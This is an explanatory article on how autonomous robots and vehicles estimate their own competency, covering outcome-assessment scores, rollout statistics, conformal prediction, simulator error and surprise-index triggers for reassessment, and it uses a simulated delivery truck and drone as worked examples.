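# How autonomous systems assess their own competency: test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based methods

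## What competency self-assessment is and how its methods are classified

Competency self-assessment is an autonomous system's own estimate of how well it can do a specified task under specified conditions, judged against a specified standard. These systems are mostly robots and vehicles that choose their own actions, but the idea applies equally to decision-making software that has no body. Some researchers say "proficiency" instead of "competency". *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure its own performance at a task in a particular setting. Roboticists still use that definition. For example, *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the starting point for a robot that runs programs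 written by a large language model.

Such an estimate is mainly used to help a person decide how far to rely on a machine. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) describes a search-and-rescue team that sends a ground robot into a disaster area while a supervisor watches video and telemetry from a safe distance. The supervisor has to choose between letting the robot drive itself and taking the controls. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) points out that a supervisor who trusts a robot too much pushes it past its limits, while one who trusts it too little leaves a capable machine idle and does the work by hand.

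A supervisor can see the rubble in the video, but one who isn't a roboticist has no good way to tell whether the robot's planner can cope with rubble of this kind. People are fairly good at judging one another's abilities from a small sample of behaviour, but Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, because machines succeed and fail in ways that people don't. The robot's own estimate is meant to fill this gap, and it can be as simple as a number and a warning. In the user study *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants learned, before a robot tried to put a Coke can in a basket, that its estimate was three successes in five attempts and that it might drop the can on the counter. They also learned that it had succeeded seven times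 in ten at a similar task, moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot.

There is some evidence that reports like these help. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment in which 255 paid participants each decided 40 times whether to dispatch a simulated delivery truck. Participants who saw the truck's self-assessments scored much better than those who didn't, and took about as long to decide.

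### The delivery truck

The truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a delivery point. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the cargo if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors give uncertain clues about the gang's location. A dispatcher, who knows little about the truck's software, can approve the run or cancel it.

Israelsen and colleagues model the truck's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choosing one action after another when the results are uncertain. It has four ingredients:

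- A set of states. Here a state is the position of the truck together with the position of the gang.
- A set of actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back, stay put.
- A transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Earlier history makes no difference once the present state is known, and this is the property that the word "Markov" refers to.
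- A reward for each step. The truck receives −100 for every step on which it is neither caught nor at the goal, −1000 if the gang catches it, and +1000 if it reaches the goal uncaught.

For simplicity, Israelsen and colleagues give the truck the gang's position. If the truck had to estimate it from sensor data alone, the problem would need a harder, partially observable model.

A policy is the rule by which the truck picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state, and a solver is an algorithm that searches for one. A solver can find an optimal policy exactly on a small road network, but the exact method has to sweep through every combination of state and action.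 This takes too long on a large network, so the truck uses an approximation.

Even with an optimal policy, the truck may fail too often to be competent for the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short road takes four steps before the goal, for a total of −400 + 1000 = +600, but on one run in five the gang catches the truck after two steps, for a total of −200 − 1000 = −1200. Ignoring the discount, the short road earns 0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 1200 = +240 on average. A safe detour takes nine steps before the goal and earns +100, so the optimal policy is to take the short road and lose the doughnuts on one run in five. A dispatcher who can tolerate only one loss in twenty should not send this truck out, even though its solver found the optimal policy.

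The problem is that the rewards make the difference between arriving and being caught worth only 20 steps of driving. In a 2022 experiment with a simulated robot on a grid, Conlon and colleagues used −1 per move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into a crater, so the difference between success and failure was worth 200 moves. A far longer detour would be worthwhile under those rewards. Neither set of rewards is authoritative, and Israelsen and colleagues call their own arbitrary.

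### Agent, context, outcome, standard

So the standard for judging the truck has to come from outside the truck's own rewards, and Israelsen and colleagues build that separation into their definitions. The *agent* is the decision-making software, including its algorithms, models and data, and any approximations it needs to reach an answer in time. The truck's hardware belongs to the *context* rather than the agent, along with the road network, the starting positions, and conditions such as heat or traffic that affect the task but aren't among the agent's variables.

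Designers have limited time and computers have limited power, so every agent relies on assumptions, including some its designers never considered. The truck's designers planned for the gang, but they may not have planned for the effect of strange weather on the roadside sensors, or for a processor that overheats on a humid afternoon. An agent that is competent in one context can therefore fail in another, even if its code stays the same. Some changes hardly matter, since a truck that can deliver doughnuts can presumably deliver bread, but an instruction to avoid potholes, added after the design was finished, could matter a lot.

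An *outcome* is a measurable result of the task, such as the time to delivery, the number of interceptions or the number of damaged doughnuts. The *competency standard* is the acceptable level of result or behaviour. A person or organisation outside the system sets it, for example through a dispatcher's preference, a company policy or a professional code. An *indicator* is a number or label that shows how outcomes or system states compare with the standard. The *evaluator* makes this comparison and can be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a city official, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself. When the agent is the evaluator, the result is a self-assessment, though the standard still comes from outside the system.

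An indicator I takes in outcomes O and states S and depends on the agent A, the context C and the standard Σ. The same truck can get a different score if any of the last three changes, so a useful competency statement is usually narrow. "The truck can safely navigate city streets" averages over so many conditions that a dispatcher can do little with it. Israelsen and colleagues contrast it with the claim that, on a named road network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km while carrying 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, with its sensors between 0 and 30 °C.

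### Before, during and after; what and how

The dispatcher may want an assessment before the run, to decide whether to approve it. New information during the run, such as a road closure, requires another. An assessment after the run considers whether the truck needs better software or hardware. Researchers call these *a priori*, *in situ* and *post hoc* assessments. Norton and colleagues link the first to prediction, the second to adaptation and the third to learning.

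The evidence differs too, because before the run the agent has only simulations and past records, whereas later it can compare real events with its predictions. An early estimate also becomes outdated as conditions change, for example when debris falls or a road floods. Repeating the whole assessment every few seconds would solve this, but it can take a lot of computing and mostly confirm that nothing has changed.

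Israelsen and colleagues draw a second distinction, between *what* an agent achieves and *how* it achieves it. The first is easy to define, for example as whether the truck arrives on time and uncaught. An outcome score can also cover driving style, such as always staying four junctions away from the gang. The second is harder to define. In their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, "how" mostly means the soundness of the process behind the agent's decisions. One of the framework's five indicators scores the expected outcomes. The other four assess whether the agent has understood what the user wants, whether its model matches the world, whether its solver has found a good policy, and what its record on similar tasks suggests.

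The distinction matters most when the forecast is bad. In one simulation, the truck's outcome score was −1, the lowest possible value, because the solver had not yet converged on a proper policy. A hard road network could have produced the same score. A dispatcher who saw only the score would cancel the run in both cases, though giving the solver more time might have been enough in the first.

### Where the field came from

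The phrase "machine self-confidence" comes from Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes, who proposed in 2015 that an autonomous system should show its operators the boundaries of its competency. Early work of this kind defined self-confidence as the agent's belief in its ability to meet a mission's goals, and displayed it on a "Trust Annunciator Panel". Designers coded the values by hand, so an expert had to foresee every scenario. Israelsen and Ahmed say their framework avoids this because the agent computes its confidence from information it already has from setting up and solving the task.

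On 31 January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a funding programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou said a supervisor needs to know when to let the machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which of several machines to send. Her example was a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

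Zhou left the choice to the passenger, but it should depend on how many tries each score is based on. If the second car made one mistake in just under a hundred tries, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate reaches up to about 5 or 6 percent, which is still below the first car's 10 percent. If it had made no mistakes in only twenty tries, the interval would reach about 17 percent, and either car could be the better choice.

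According to DARPA's *CAML*, the programme aimed for a learning system to go beyond scores and identify what abilities it has learned, under what conditions it learned them, and where its strategies apply. Contractors also had to propose ways to validate the assessments. The programme is now complete.

### Three families of methods

By the early 2020s, there were enough techniques to need classifying. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024, *ACM Computing Surveys*) supplied the classification now in use. It groups the techniques into three families, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise.

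*Test-based methods* use statistics to compare predicted or observed behaviour with a standard or a model. The truck might simulate a thousand deliveries, calculate the share in which it arrives on time without being caught, and compare that share with the rate the dispatcher requires.

*Learning-based methods* fit a model of the system's competency to data or feedback from past tasks. After a few hundred real deliveries, the truck might have a model that predicts failure from the weather, the hour and the district, or from the times a human driver took over.

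*Knowledge-based methods* assess competency using facts and rules that experts have encoded, for instance in a database or an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. If a rule in the truck's database requires working roadside sensors, and an entry lists their minimum operating temperature as 0 °C, the truck can rule out the run based on a forecast of −5 °C, without simulations or data from past cold days.

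The survey classifies methods by type of algorithm, which in effect means by the source of the competency estimate. This classification is useful to someone building a self-assessment system because each type of method requires something different: a model that can make predictions, a store of past experience, or an expert with time to write down what they know.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by the same authors, classifies methods by when the assessment happens. Methods used before a mission rely on simulation or previous experience. Methods used during a mission are classifiers that recognise poor behaviour and monitors that watch the robot's current state. These groups don't correspond to the test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based categories. For example, the paper lists a framework by Frasca and colleagues, which reasons over the preconditions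 and postconditions of each step in a task, among the methods for use before a mission. Israelsen and colleagues classify the same framework as knowledge-based and note that it works before, during and after a task. A supervisor mostly cares about timing, because deciding whether to send a truck requires an estimate before it leaves.

Some systems do not fit neatly into one family. Israelsen and colleagues call their own framework something of a hybrid. A newer robot, built by Guarino and colleagues, is close to the knowledge-based pattern because it checks a structured description of its own body and software before it acts, and reports a task as blocked if it finds no support for it. But a program generates most of the description from the robot's configuration files and live software, and a language model does the reasoning, so the system hardly relies on an expert to write down rules.

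### Two neighbouring fields

Explainable AI, the study of how to make a machine's decisions understandable to people, overlaps with self-assessment enough to cause confusion. Its methods typically explain particular decisions, such as that the truck turned left because the sensors placed the gang straight ahead. Such explanations can be correct at every junction even if the truck is eventually captured. Self-assessment takes the decision process as given and evaluates whether it is good enough for the task. Israelsen and colleagues observe that many explanation methods assume the agent can do its job, which is what self-assessment tries to determine.

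Researchers disagree about how self-assessment relates to explainable AI. According to Israelsen and colleagues, Conlon and colleagues treat self-assessment as a special class of problem within explainable AI, since a comparison with a standard helps to justify the claim that an agent can meet its objectives. Norton and colleagues hold that the fields overlap and that neither contains the other. Their view is more convincing, because a bare forecast that the truck will arrive uncaught in four runs out of five is a self-assessment but explains nothing. Explanations can still be useful evidence. Some methods identify critical states, the situations in which a wrong action has the worst consequences. A designer could study those states to find where the truck is most likely to fail, provided the rewards are right and the policy covers the states that matter.

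Metareasoning, in which a system reasons about its own reasoning, is the other related field. Much of it aims to improve immediate performance. For example, a truck might learn when to switch from a fast policy to a cautious one, which only requires it to estimate which policy is better at the moment. It doesn't have to assess whether either policy meets the dispatcher's standard, or report anything to the dispatcher.

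The boundary is unclear here because a system can use a real self-assessment to change its own behaviour. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues built agents that learn from experience and human feedback how much autonomy to take in different conditions. Israelsen and colleagues list this work among the learning-based methods, but note that its main aim is to improve performance on a single problem. Such a system falls within the subject if it estimates its competency in a way that someone could check against an outside standard, whatever it then does with the estimate.

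## Before the task: simulating outcomes and comparing them with a standard

Before the truck leaves, a test-based method usually runs the task many times in a world model, which is a simulator or learned model that predicts what happens after each action. It then compares the results of these runs, called rollouts, with what the dispatcher would accept. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* notes that the world model can be a planner's internal model, a neural network or a detailed physics simulator, as long as it can generate random rollouts.

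Suppose a small drone has one minute to visit as many as it can of six targets. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an outcome that the supervisor cares about and that the simulator can measure. Here it is the number of targets visited.
2. Rank the possible values from least to most desirable and number the ranks. More targets are better, so the rank z is simply the count. For arrival time the order reverses, because earlier is better. A long scale such as battery charge can go into bands of 10 percent.
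3. Set z*, the lowest acceptable rank. This is the competency standard, so the supervisor sets it.
4. Run the rollouts, using the policy the drone will fly with and the conditions it will start in. The share of rollouts that end in each rank is an estimate of its probability, P(z).
5. Compute an indicator that weighs the ranks at or above z* against the ranks below it.
6. Translate the indicator into a label, such as "good" or "very bad".

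Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) introduced this version as generalized outcome assessment in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An older indicator, called outcome assessment, omits the ranking and uses each rollout's total reward as the outcome.

### Why expected reward is a poor standard

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons against skipping the indicator too and having the dispatcher just require a minimum expected total reward. That option would be even simpler, since the truck's solver already computes the expected total reward.

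One limitation is that an average hides the spread of outcomes. The short road described earlier earns +600 on four runs in five and −1200 on the other, for an average of +240. Suppose there is also a detour on which the truck always arrives, earning +300 on two runs in five, when it takes seven steps before the goal, and +200 on the rest, when it takes eight. The average is again +240. The two roads have the same expected reward, although the short road loses a fifth of the doughnuts.

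The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. If the designer divides every reward by ten, the truck drives exactly as before, but the short road is now worth +24. A dispatcher who had asked for at least +100 would now reject the truck.

The numbers also mean little to a user, because designers adjust rewards to produce behaviour that looks right, not to measure what people want. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tuned a reward function in which capturing a target added 10 and hitting the ground subtracted 0.01. That may have worked for steering the aircraft, but a supervisor who set a minimum total reward would in effect have been ignoring crashes. Most supervisors won't know the reward function well enough to set a sensible minimum.

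### Outcome assessment

Israelsen and colleagues instead borrow a measure from finance, where an investor wants to know how far a portfolio is likely to end up above or below a target. For an outcome z and a standard z*, it uses two averages over all rollouts:

- U, the upper partial moment, is the average of z − z*, with every rollout that falls short counted as zero.
- L, the lower partial moment, is the average of z* − z, with every rollout that meets the standard counted as zero.

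The ratio U/L is 1 when the gains and shortfalls balance. It approaches 0 when shortfalls dominate and grows without limit when gains do. A scale like that is awkward to show to a dispatcher, so Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio, which runs from minus to plus infinity, and pass it through a logistic function stretched to run from −1 to 1:

2 / (1 + e^(−ln(U/L))) − 1 = 2 / (1 + L/U) − 1 = (U − L) / (U + L)

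With z* = 0, the short road has U = 0.8 × 600 = 480 and L = 0.2 × 1200 = 240, so it scores 240/720, or 0.33. The detour's reward never falls below zero, so it scores 1. Unlike expected reward, the score distinguishes the two roads.

The score differs less from expected reward than it seems to, though. U − L always equals the average outcome minus z*, so the score's sign depends only on whether the average beats the standard. The spread of outcomes affects only the score's size. The short road gets a positive score, even though a dispatcher who tolerates at most one loss in twenty should refuse it.

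The score also doesn't reflect the scale of outcomes. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, an outcome equally likely to be −5 or 25 scores 2/3 against a standard of zero. An even chance of −50 or 250 would get the same score. A moderately positive score can therefore mean frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or frequent small losses with a rare large gain. Israelsen and colleagues suggest remedies including squaring the margins so that large ones weigh more, setting separate thresholds for gains and losses, and plotting the score over a range of standards.

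They tested the indicator on the delivery truck, using an exact optimal policy and taking total undiscounted reward as the outcome. Reaching the goal adds 1000 to the reward and each step on the way subtracts 100, so setting z* = 0 means the truck meets the standard if it reaches the goal uncaught in no more than ten steps. In 10,000 rollouts on a typical road network, the rewards fell into two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures, and captures were slightly more common. The score was negative. Because the policy was optimal, this was due to the roads and the starting positions.

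They then ran 1,000 rollouts on each of three networks. On one, the truck could not avoid capture, and the score showed no chance of success. Another gave the truck some chance of escape but few paths to the goal, and the score was still low. The last had several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score rose sharply. The truck's software was the same on all three networks, so the indicator was responding to the context, as it should.

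These runs also exposed a problem with using reward as the outcome. A truck that evades the gang for a while and arrives after fifteen steps has a total reward of −500, which counts as a failure even though it delivered every doughnut. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the score measured how quickly the truck could reach the goal and largely missed how well it could evade the gang. Removing the penalty for each step would not fix this, because z* = 0 would then mean something different.

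### Scoring ranked outcomes

Generalized outcome assessment avoids the problem by scoring outcomes that the supervisor has ranked directly. The formula keeps the same shape, (U − L)/(U + L), with sums over ranks:

- U is the sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over all ranks at or above z*.
- L is the sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over all ranks below z*.

Because of the extra 1 in U, a rollout that exactly meets the standard still adds to U. Without it, a drone that always visited exactly three targets would have U = 0 and L = 0 against a standard of three, so it would have no score.

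The formula printed in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* contains a mistake. The paper puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and applies the logistic function to the raw ratio, as 1/(1 + e^(−U/L)). Because the ratio is never negative, the score can never fall below 0.5, so the labels "bad" and "very bad", which cover scores under 0.4, could never appear. The logistic function has to be applied to the logarithm of the ratio, which gives U/(U + L). This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the ratio as running from negative to positive infinity, which is true only of its logarithm. The paper's label boundaries of 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 also correspond to −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, and Conlon and colleagues use essentially those boundaries, with the correct formula, for their aircraft.

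Now suppose that the drone visits no targets in 1 of 25 rollouts, one target in 3 rollouts, two in 6, three in 11 and four in 4. For z* = 3, the 11 rollouts with three targets count once each and the 4 rollouts with four targets count twice each, so U = (11 + 8)/25 = 0.76. The drone falls short by three targets in 1 rollout, by two in 3 rollouts and by one in 6 rollouts, so L = (3 + 6 + 6)/25 = 0.60. The score is (0.76 − 0.60)/(0.76 + 0.60), or about 0.12.

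| Standard | U | L | Score | Label | Share of rollouts that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 targets | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.78 | very good | 84% |
| At least 3 targets | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.12 | fair | 60% |
| At least 4 targets | 0.16 | 1.44 | −0.80 | very bad | 16% |

With the misprinted formula, the standard of four targets would have scored 0.53 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the supervisor would have read "fair".

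The drone visits three or more targets in 60 percent of rollouts, but its score for that standard is 0.12, or 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 1. So the score is not a probability, and it can differ greatly from the success rate. If 15 runs visited three targets and the other 10 visited none, the success rate would still be 60 percent, but the score would be −0.33, which is "bad". The score would be 0.71, which is "very good", with the same success rate if 15 runs visited all six targets and 10 visited two. Conlon and colleagues explain "bad" as a high but not certain chance of failure and "very good" as a high certainty of success, but neither description fits a drone that succeeds in 60 percent of runs.

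I think the score can still be useful, since a supervisor may well care whether a failed flight falls short by one target or by three. But someone deciding whether to launch will usually also want the success rate, which can be calculated from the same rollouts.

### How many rollouts are enough

Twenty-five rollouts give only an imprecise estimate. If the drone meets the standard in 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its simulated success rate runs from about 39 to 79 percent. The score of 0.12 above has a standard error of roughly 0.22, so another batch of 25 rollouts could easily lead to a label of "bad" or "good".

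A perfect record is more likely to mislead. When no rollout fails, L is zero and the score is exactly 1, whether there were ten rollouts or ten thousand. But a system that succeeds with probability p gets through n independent rollouts without a failure with probability pⁿ, and the lowest p that 95 percent confidence allows is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05:

| Rollouts, all successful | Lowest success rate supported |
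|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* used ten rollouts for each assessment. If all ten succeed, it gets the highest possible score, but its true failure rate could still be one in four. A dispatcher who tolerates one failure in twenty needs 59 rollouts if all of them succeed, and more if any fail.

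The obstacle is simulation time, which grows with the number of rollouts multiplied by the number of steps in each. Conlon and colleagues needed about 47 seconds to simulate 25 one-minute flights on a laptop, while computing the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. At that pace, 299 flights would take more than nine minutes, which is acceptable the evening before a mission but not while a crew waits on a runway.

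### Conformal prediction

More rollouts give a more precise estimate of how the drone performs in the simulator, but they don't correct errors in the simulator itself. Conformal prediction addresses prediction errors by comparing a predictor's past predictions with what actually happened, then widening or shifting its new predictions accordingly.

Suppose the truck has a program that predicts the total reward of a run, and records of 99 runs that were not used to train it. The designer calculates how far off the prediction was for each run. The coming run will add a 100th error. If nothing sets that run apart from the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by size. There is then a 90 percent chance that it will be no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 past errors, so a band extending that far on either side of the prediction will contain the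 true result 90 percent of the time. This holds for any distribution of errors and any quality of program, although a less accurate program gets a wider band.

A dispatcher, by contrast, usually starts with a fixed acceptable range and needs to know how likely the truck is to finish within it. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) adapts conformal prediction to estimate this probability. The user sets a target interval for the total reward at the end of the task, and at every step the system estimates the probability of finishing inside it. If the estimate drops below an agreed level, such as 0.99, the system alerts the user. Guyer and Dietterich call this an autonomy contract. The estimate at the first step serves as an assessment before the task.

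Their method works as follows:

1. Collect complete runs of the task under a fixed policy, and divide them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a model that takes the current state and gives, for any reward y, the probability that the run will end at or below y.
3. For each calibration run, look up the probability that the model gave to ending at or below the reward the run actually earned. If the model is right, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is too optimistic, they crowd towards 0.
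4. For a new run, take the model's probability of ending at or below y and replace it with the share of calibration numbers that lie below it. With n calibration runs, the exact formula is the count of such numbers divided by n + 1, plus 1/(2n + 2).
5. Do this for both ends of the target interval and subtract.

Suppose the model gives the truck a 10 percent chance of ending with less than zero. Among 99 calibration runs, 25 have numbers below 0.10, where an accurate model would have produced about ten. The corrected probability is 25/100 + 1/200, or 25.5 percent. The model underestimated the chance of low outcomes in the calibration runs, and the correction assumes it is doing so again.

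Guyer and Dietterich prove that the corrected probabilities are calibrated to within 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of calibration runs. For any β between 0 and 1, the actual reward falls at or below the method's predicted β-quantile with a probability within that margin of β. Their experiments used 2,500 calibration runs, which gives a margin of about 0.0002.

Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2, where the enemy receives a random number of reinforcements partway through, and on a simulated river network where a manager removes invasive tamarisk trees on a limited budget. Each had 10,000 runs, half of them kept for testing. Intervals meant to contain 80 percent of final rewards contained 80.3 percent in StarCraft and 79.9 percent on the river. The estimated probabilities of hitting the target interval differed from the observed rates by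 an average of about 0.013 in StarCraft and 0.004 on the river. These are good results, but Guyer and Dietterich did not run the same model without the conformal correction, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from it.

The guarantee holds on average over all runs, not for each kind of run. If one day in five is wet, a truck's 90 percent intervals could contain 98 percent of results on dry days and only 58 percent on wet ones, and still contain 90 percent overall. On a wet day, a dispatcher would want the wet-day figure. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so it does not limit the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a long run.

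The method's advantage over outcome assessment is that it produces an actual probability. In the experiments its target is a total reward, which has all the drawbacks of reward as a standard. But Guyer and Dietterich allow any numerical summary of behaviour, so a user could ask about delivery time or battery charge instead.

All of this holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of the runs, new one included, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Random runs of one policy in one simulator meet this condition, but real deployments often don't. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to flag robot failures, warns that successive measurements from a working robot depend on one another, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changing surroundings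 all shift the data. A new policy also shifts the data, so the old runs no longer show how the system behaves.

### When the simulator is wrong

Calibrating in a simulator and then deploying in the real world breaks exchangeability. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured the effect in a related problem, estimating a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. There are almost no labelled photographs from orbit, so Dolgov trained a deliberately simple neural network on computer-generated images and calibrated its error bands to contain 90 percent of errors. The bands did so on new computer-generated images, but on photographs of a physical mock-up they contained only 9 to 15 percent of the orientation errors under a harsh lamp and 21 to 38 percent under soft light. The image generator had left out glare, hard shadows and overexposed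 pixels. A better network might make smaller errors, but its error bands would still be calibrated to the generated images rather than the photographs.

As with the network's output, nothing in the rollout results shows whether the simulation is wrong. A score of 0.78 looks the same whether or not the simulated wind is realistic. The forecast assumes that the world model has the right dynamics, that the rollouts start from the conditions the system will meet and use the policy it will run, and that the simulator's criterion for success matches the supervisor's.

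Researchers working on robot arms increasingly use learned world models that generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to. In a favourable case, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted with real success rates for six robot policies and found a correlation of 0.983. This is a strong result for choosing between policies, but it is less useful for judging whether a policy meets a standard, because the correlation would be the same if every forecast were ten percentage points too high.

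Such errors occur in both directions. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world models tended to show a robot completing grasps that had in fact failed. The line fitted to their forecasts predicts a success rate of about 18 percent for a policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time, but it is nearly accurate for a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports the opposite error in a comparison model, which underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own model was off by 2.8 points on average, although the reference was a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

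A world model can also be accurate in familiar conditions and fail when they change, which is when a supervisor most needs the forecast. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) moved, turned or resized objects in simulated scenes so that a policy's success rate dropped, then checked whether seven learned world models reproduced the drop. In one set of tasks, 95.2 percent of the models' responses understated the change. The models also predicted the wrong kind of failure. For example, when a robot actually dropped a cloth, the generated video might show it reaching for the basket instead. An engineer relying on that video would be right to expect a failure but would fix the wrong part.

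A system may also overestimate its competency if it plans with the same world model that it uses to assess itself. The planner searches for actions that turn out well in the model, and some of them do so only because the model is wrong. Rollouts in the same model will repeat the error and count those actions as successes, so a separate simulator gives a better assessment. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing simulators for errors that a planner can exploit.

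Real trials are the best protection against simulator errors, even if there are only a few. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a small number of them with many simulated runs to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. In an invented example, the truck succeeds in 14 of 20 real deliveries, while the simulator, given the same roads and starting positions, predicts 18 successes, which is too optimistic by 20 percentage points. If the simulator then predicts 90 percent success over 1,000 other deliveries, subtracting that error gives a fairer estimate of 70 percent. The uncertainty in this estimate comes mostly from the 20 real deliveries, so the 1,000 simulated ones don't make it look more precise than it is.

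Even this helps only if the real trials resemble the task ahead. One test in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* placed a wall across the robot's route but left it out of the robot's world model. In every rollout before departure, the simulated robot drove straight through the wall's location, and more rollouts would not have revealed the error. The first evidence of it came when the robot sensed the wall after setting off. The wall blocked its way, so its measured positions then moved further and further from the predicted ones.

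## During the task: testing whether predictions and assumptions still hold

A forecast can be wrong from the start, as it was for the robot that encountered the wall, or become outdated during the task. The robot needs to detect the error while it can still respond.

Repeating the whole assessment every second would take far too long. In the simulated experiments of *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, one assessment took about 46 seconds, so a one-minute drive would need about 46 minutes of computing. The paper therefore proposes running a faster test every second and repeating the rollouts only when that test gives a reason to. The test takes about 0.003 seconds and compares the robot's measured position with the position that the last rollouts predicted for that moment.

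### The surprise index

A test of whether a prediction still holds has to account for how precise the prediction was. A half-metre error matters if the model predicted the position to within a few centimetres, but means little if it predicted the position only to within several metres. The surprise index accounts for this precision. It is the total probability, under the model, of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so an index near 0 means that the observation was very surprising. Habbema proposed the index in 1976 for medical diagnosis, and Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015) suggested it for autonomous systems in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*.

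Suppose the truck's model gives the gang a 70 percent chance of going straight on at a junction, 20 percent of turning left, 8 percent of turning right and 2 percent of turning back. If the gang turns right, only turning back was less likely, so the index is 0.02. If it turns left, the index is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

For a continuous quantity such as position, the sum becomes an area under a curve. Suppose the model predicts a robot's position along a corridor as a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, and the robot turns out to be at 7 m. The less likely positions are those beyond 7 m and those short of 3 m, and each of these tails has a probability of about 2.3 percent, so the index is about 0.05. If the robot had been at 5.5 m, the index would have been 0.62. In this example, the index is the same as a two-sided p-value.

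The probability of the observation itself is simpler to use than the surprise index, but it shrinks as the model covers more possibilities. Zagorecki and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Five heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 32 and twenty heads have a probability of about one in a million, but the model of the coin is equally correct in both cases. The surprise index stays between 0 and 1 however many outcomes there are. However, it only makes sense for predictions that favour some outcomes over others. All sequences of fair tosses are equally likely, so none is less likely than the one observed, and every sequence gets an index of 0.

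With many variables, computing the index exactly can require going through every combination of their values. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, found a shortcut for measurements y that jointly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They compute the squared distance from the prediction, scaled by the predicted spread:

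ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The index is then the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom for each number measured exceeds ε. In the corridor example, ε = (7 − 5)²/1² = 4 with one degree of freedom, so the index is again 0.05.

A low index means either that the model is wrong or that it is right and something rare has happened. One observation isn't enough to tell which, so it is hard to choose an alarm level.

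### Reassessing after a surprise

The algorithm in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* is called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment. It works as follows:

1. Before departure, run the rollouts and compute the outcome score described in the previous section. For each second of the task, also store the mean and standard deviation of the simulated positions.
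2. During the task, measure the robot's position once a second. Compute a separate surprise index for each of the coordinates x, y and z, using the predictions stored for that second.
3. Take the lowest of the three indices. The paper calls this number the model quality assessment, and uses it as the indicator of whether the robot's model matches the world.
4. If the number is at or above a threshold, carry on.
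5. If it is below the threshold, rerun the rollouts from the robot's present position, in a world model that includes any obstacles the robot has sensed since the last run. Replace the stored predictions, recompute the outcome score and report it to the supervisor.

The algorithm uses the lowest index because an average could hide a problem, such as a robot that is exactly on schedule along a corridor but drifting sideways into the wall. It also replaces the predictions, because otherwise a robot that lost ten seconds to a harmless delay would stay behind its old schedule and set off an alarm at every later check.

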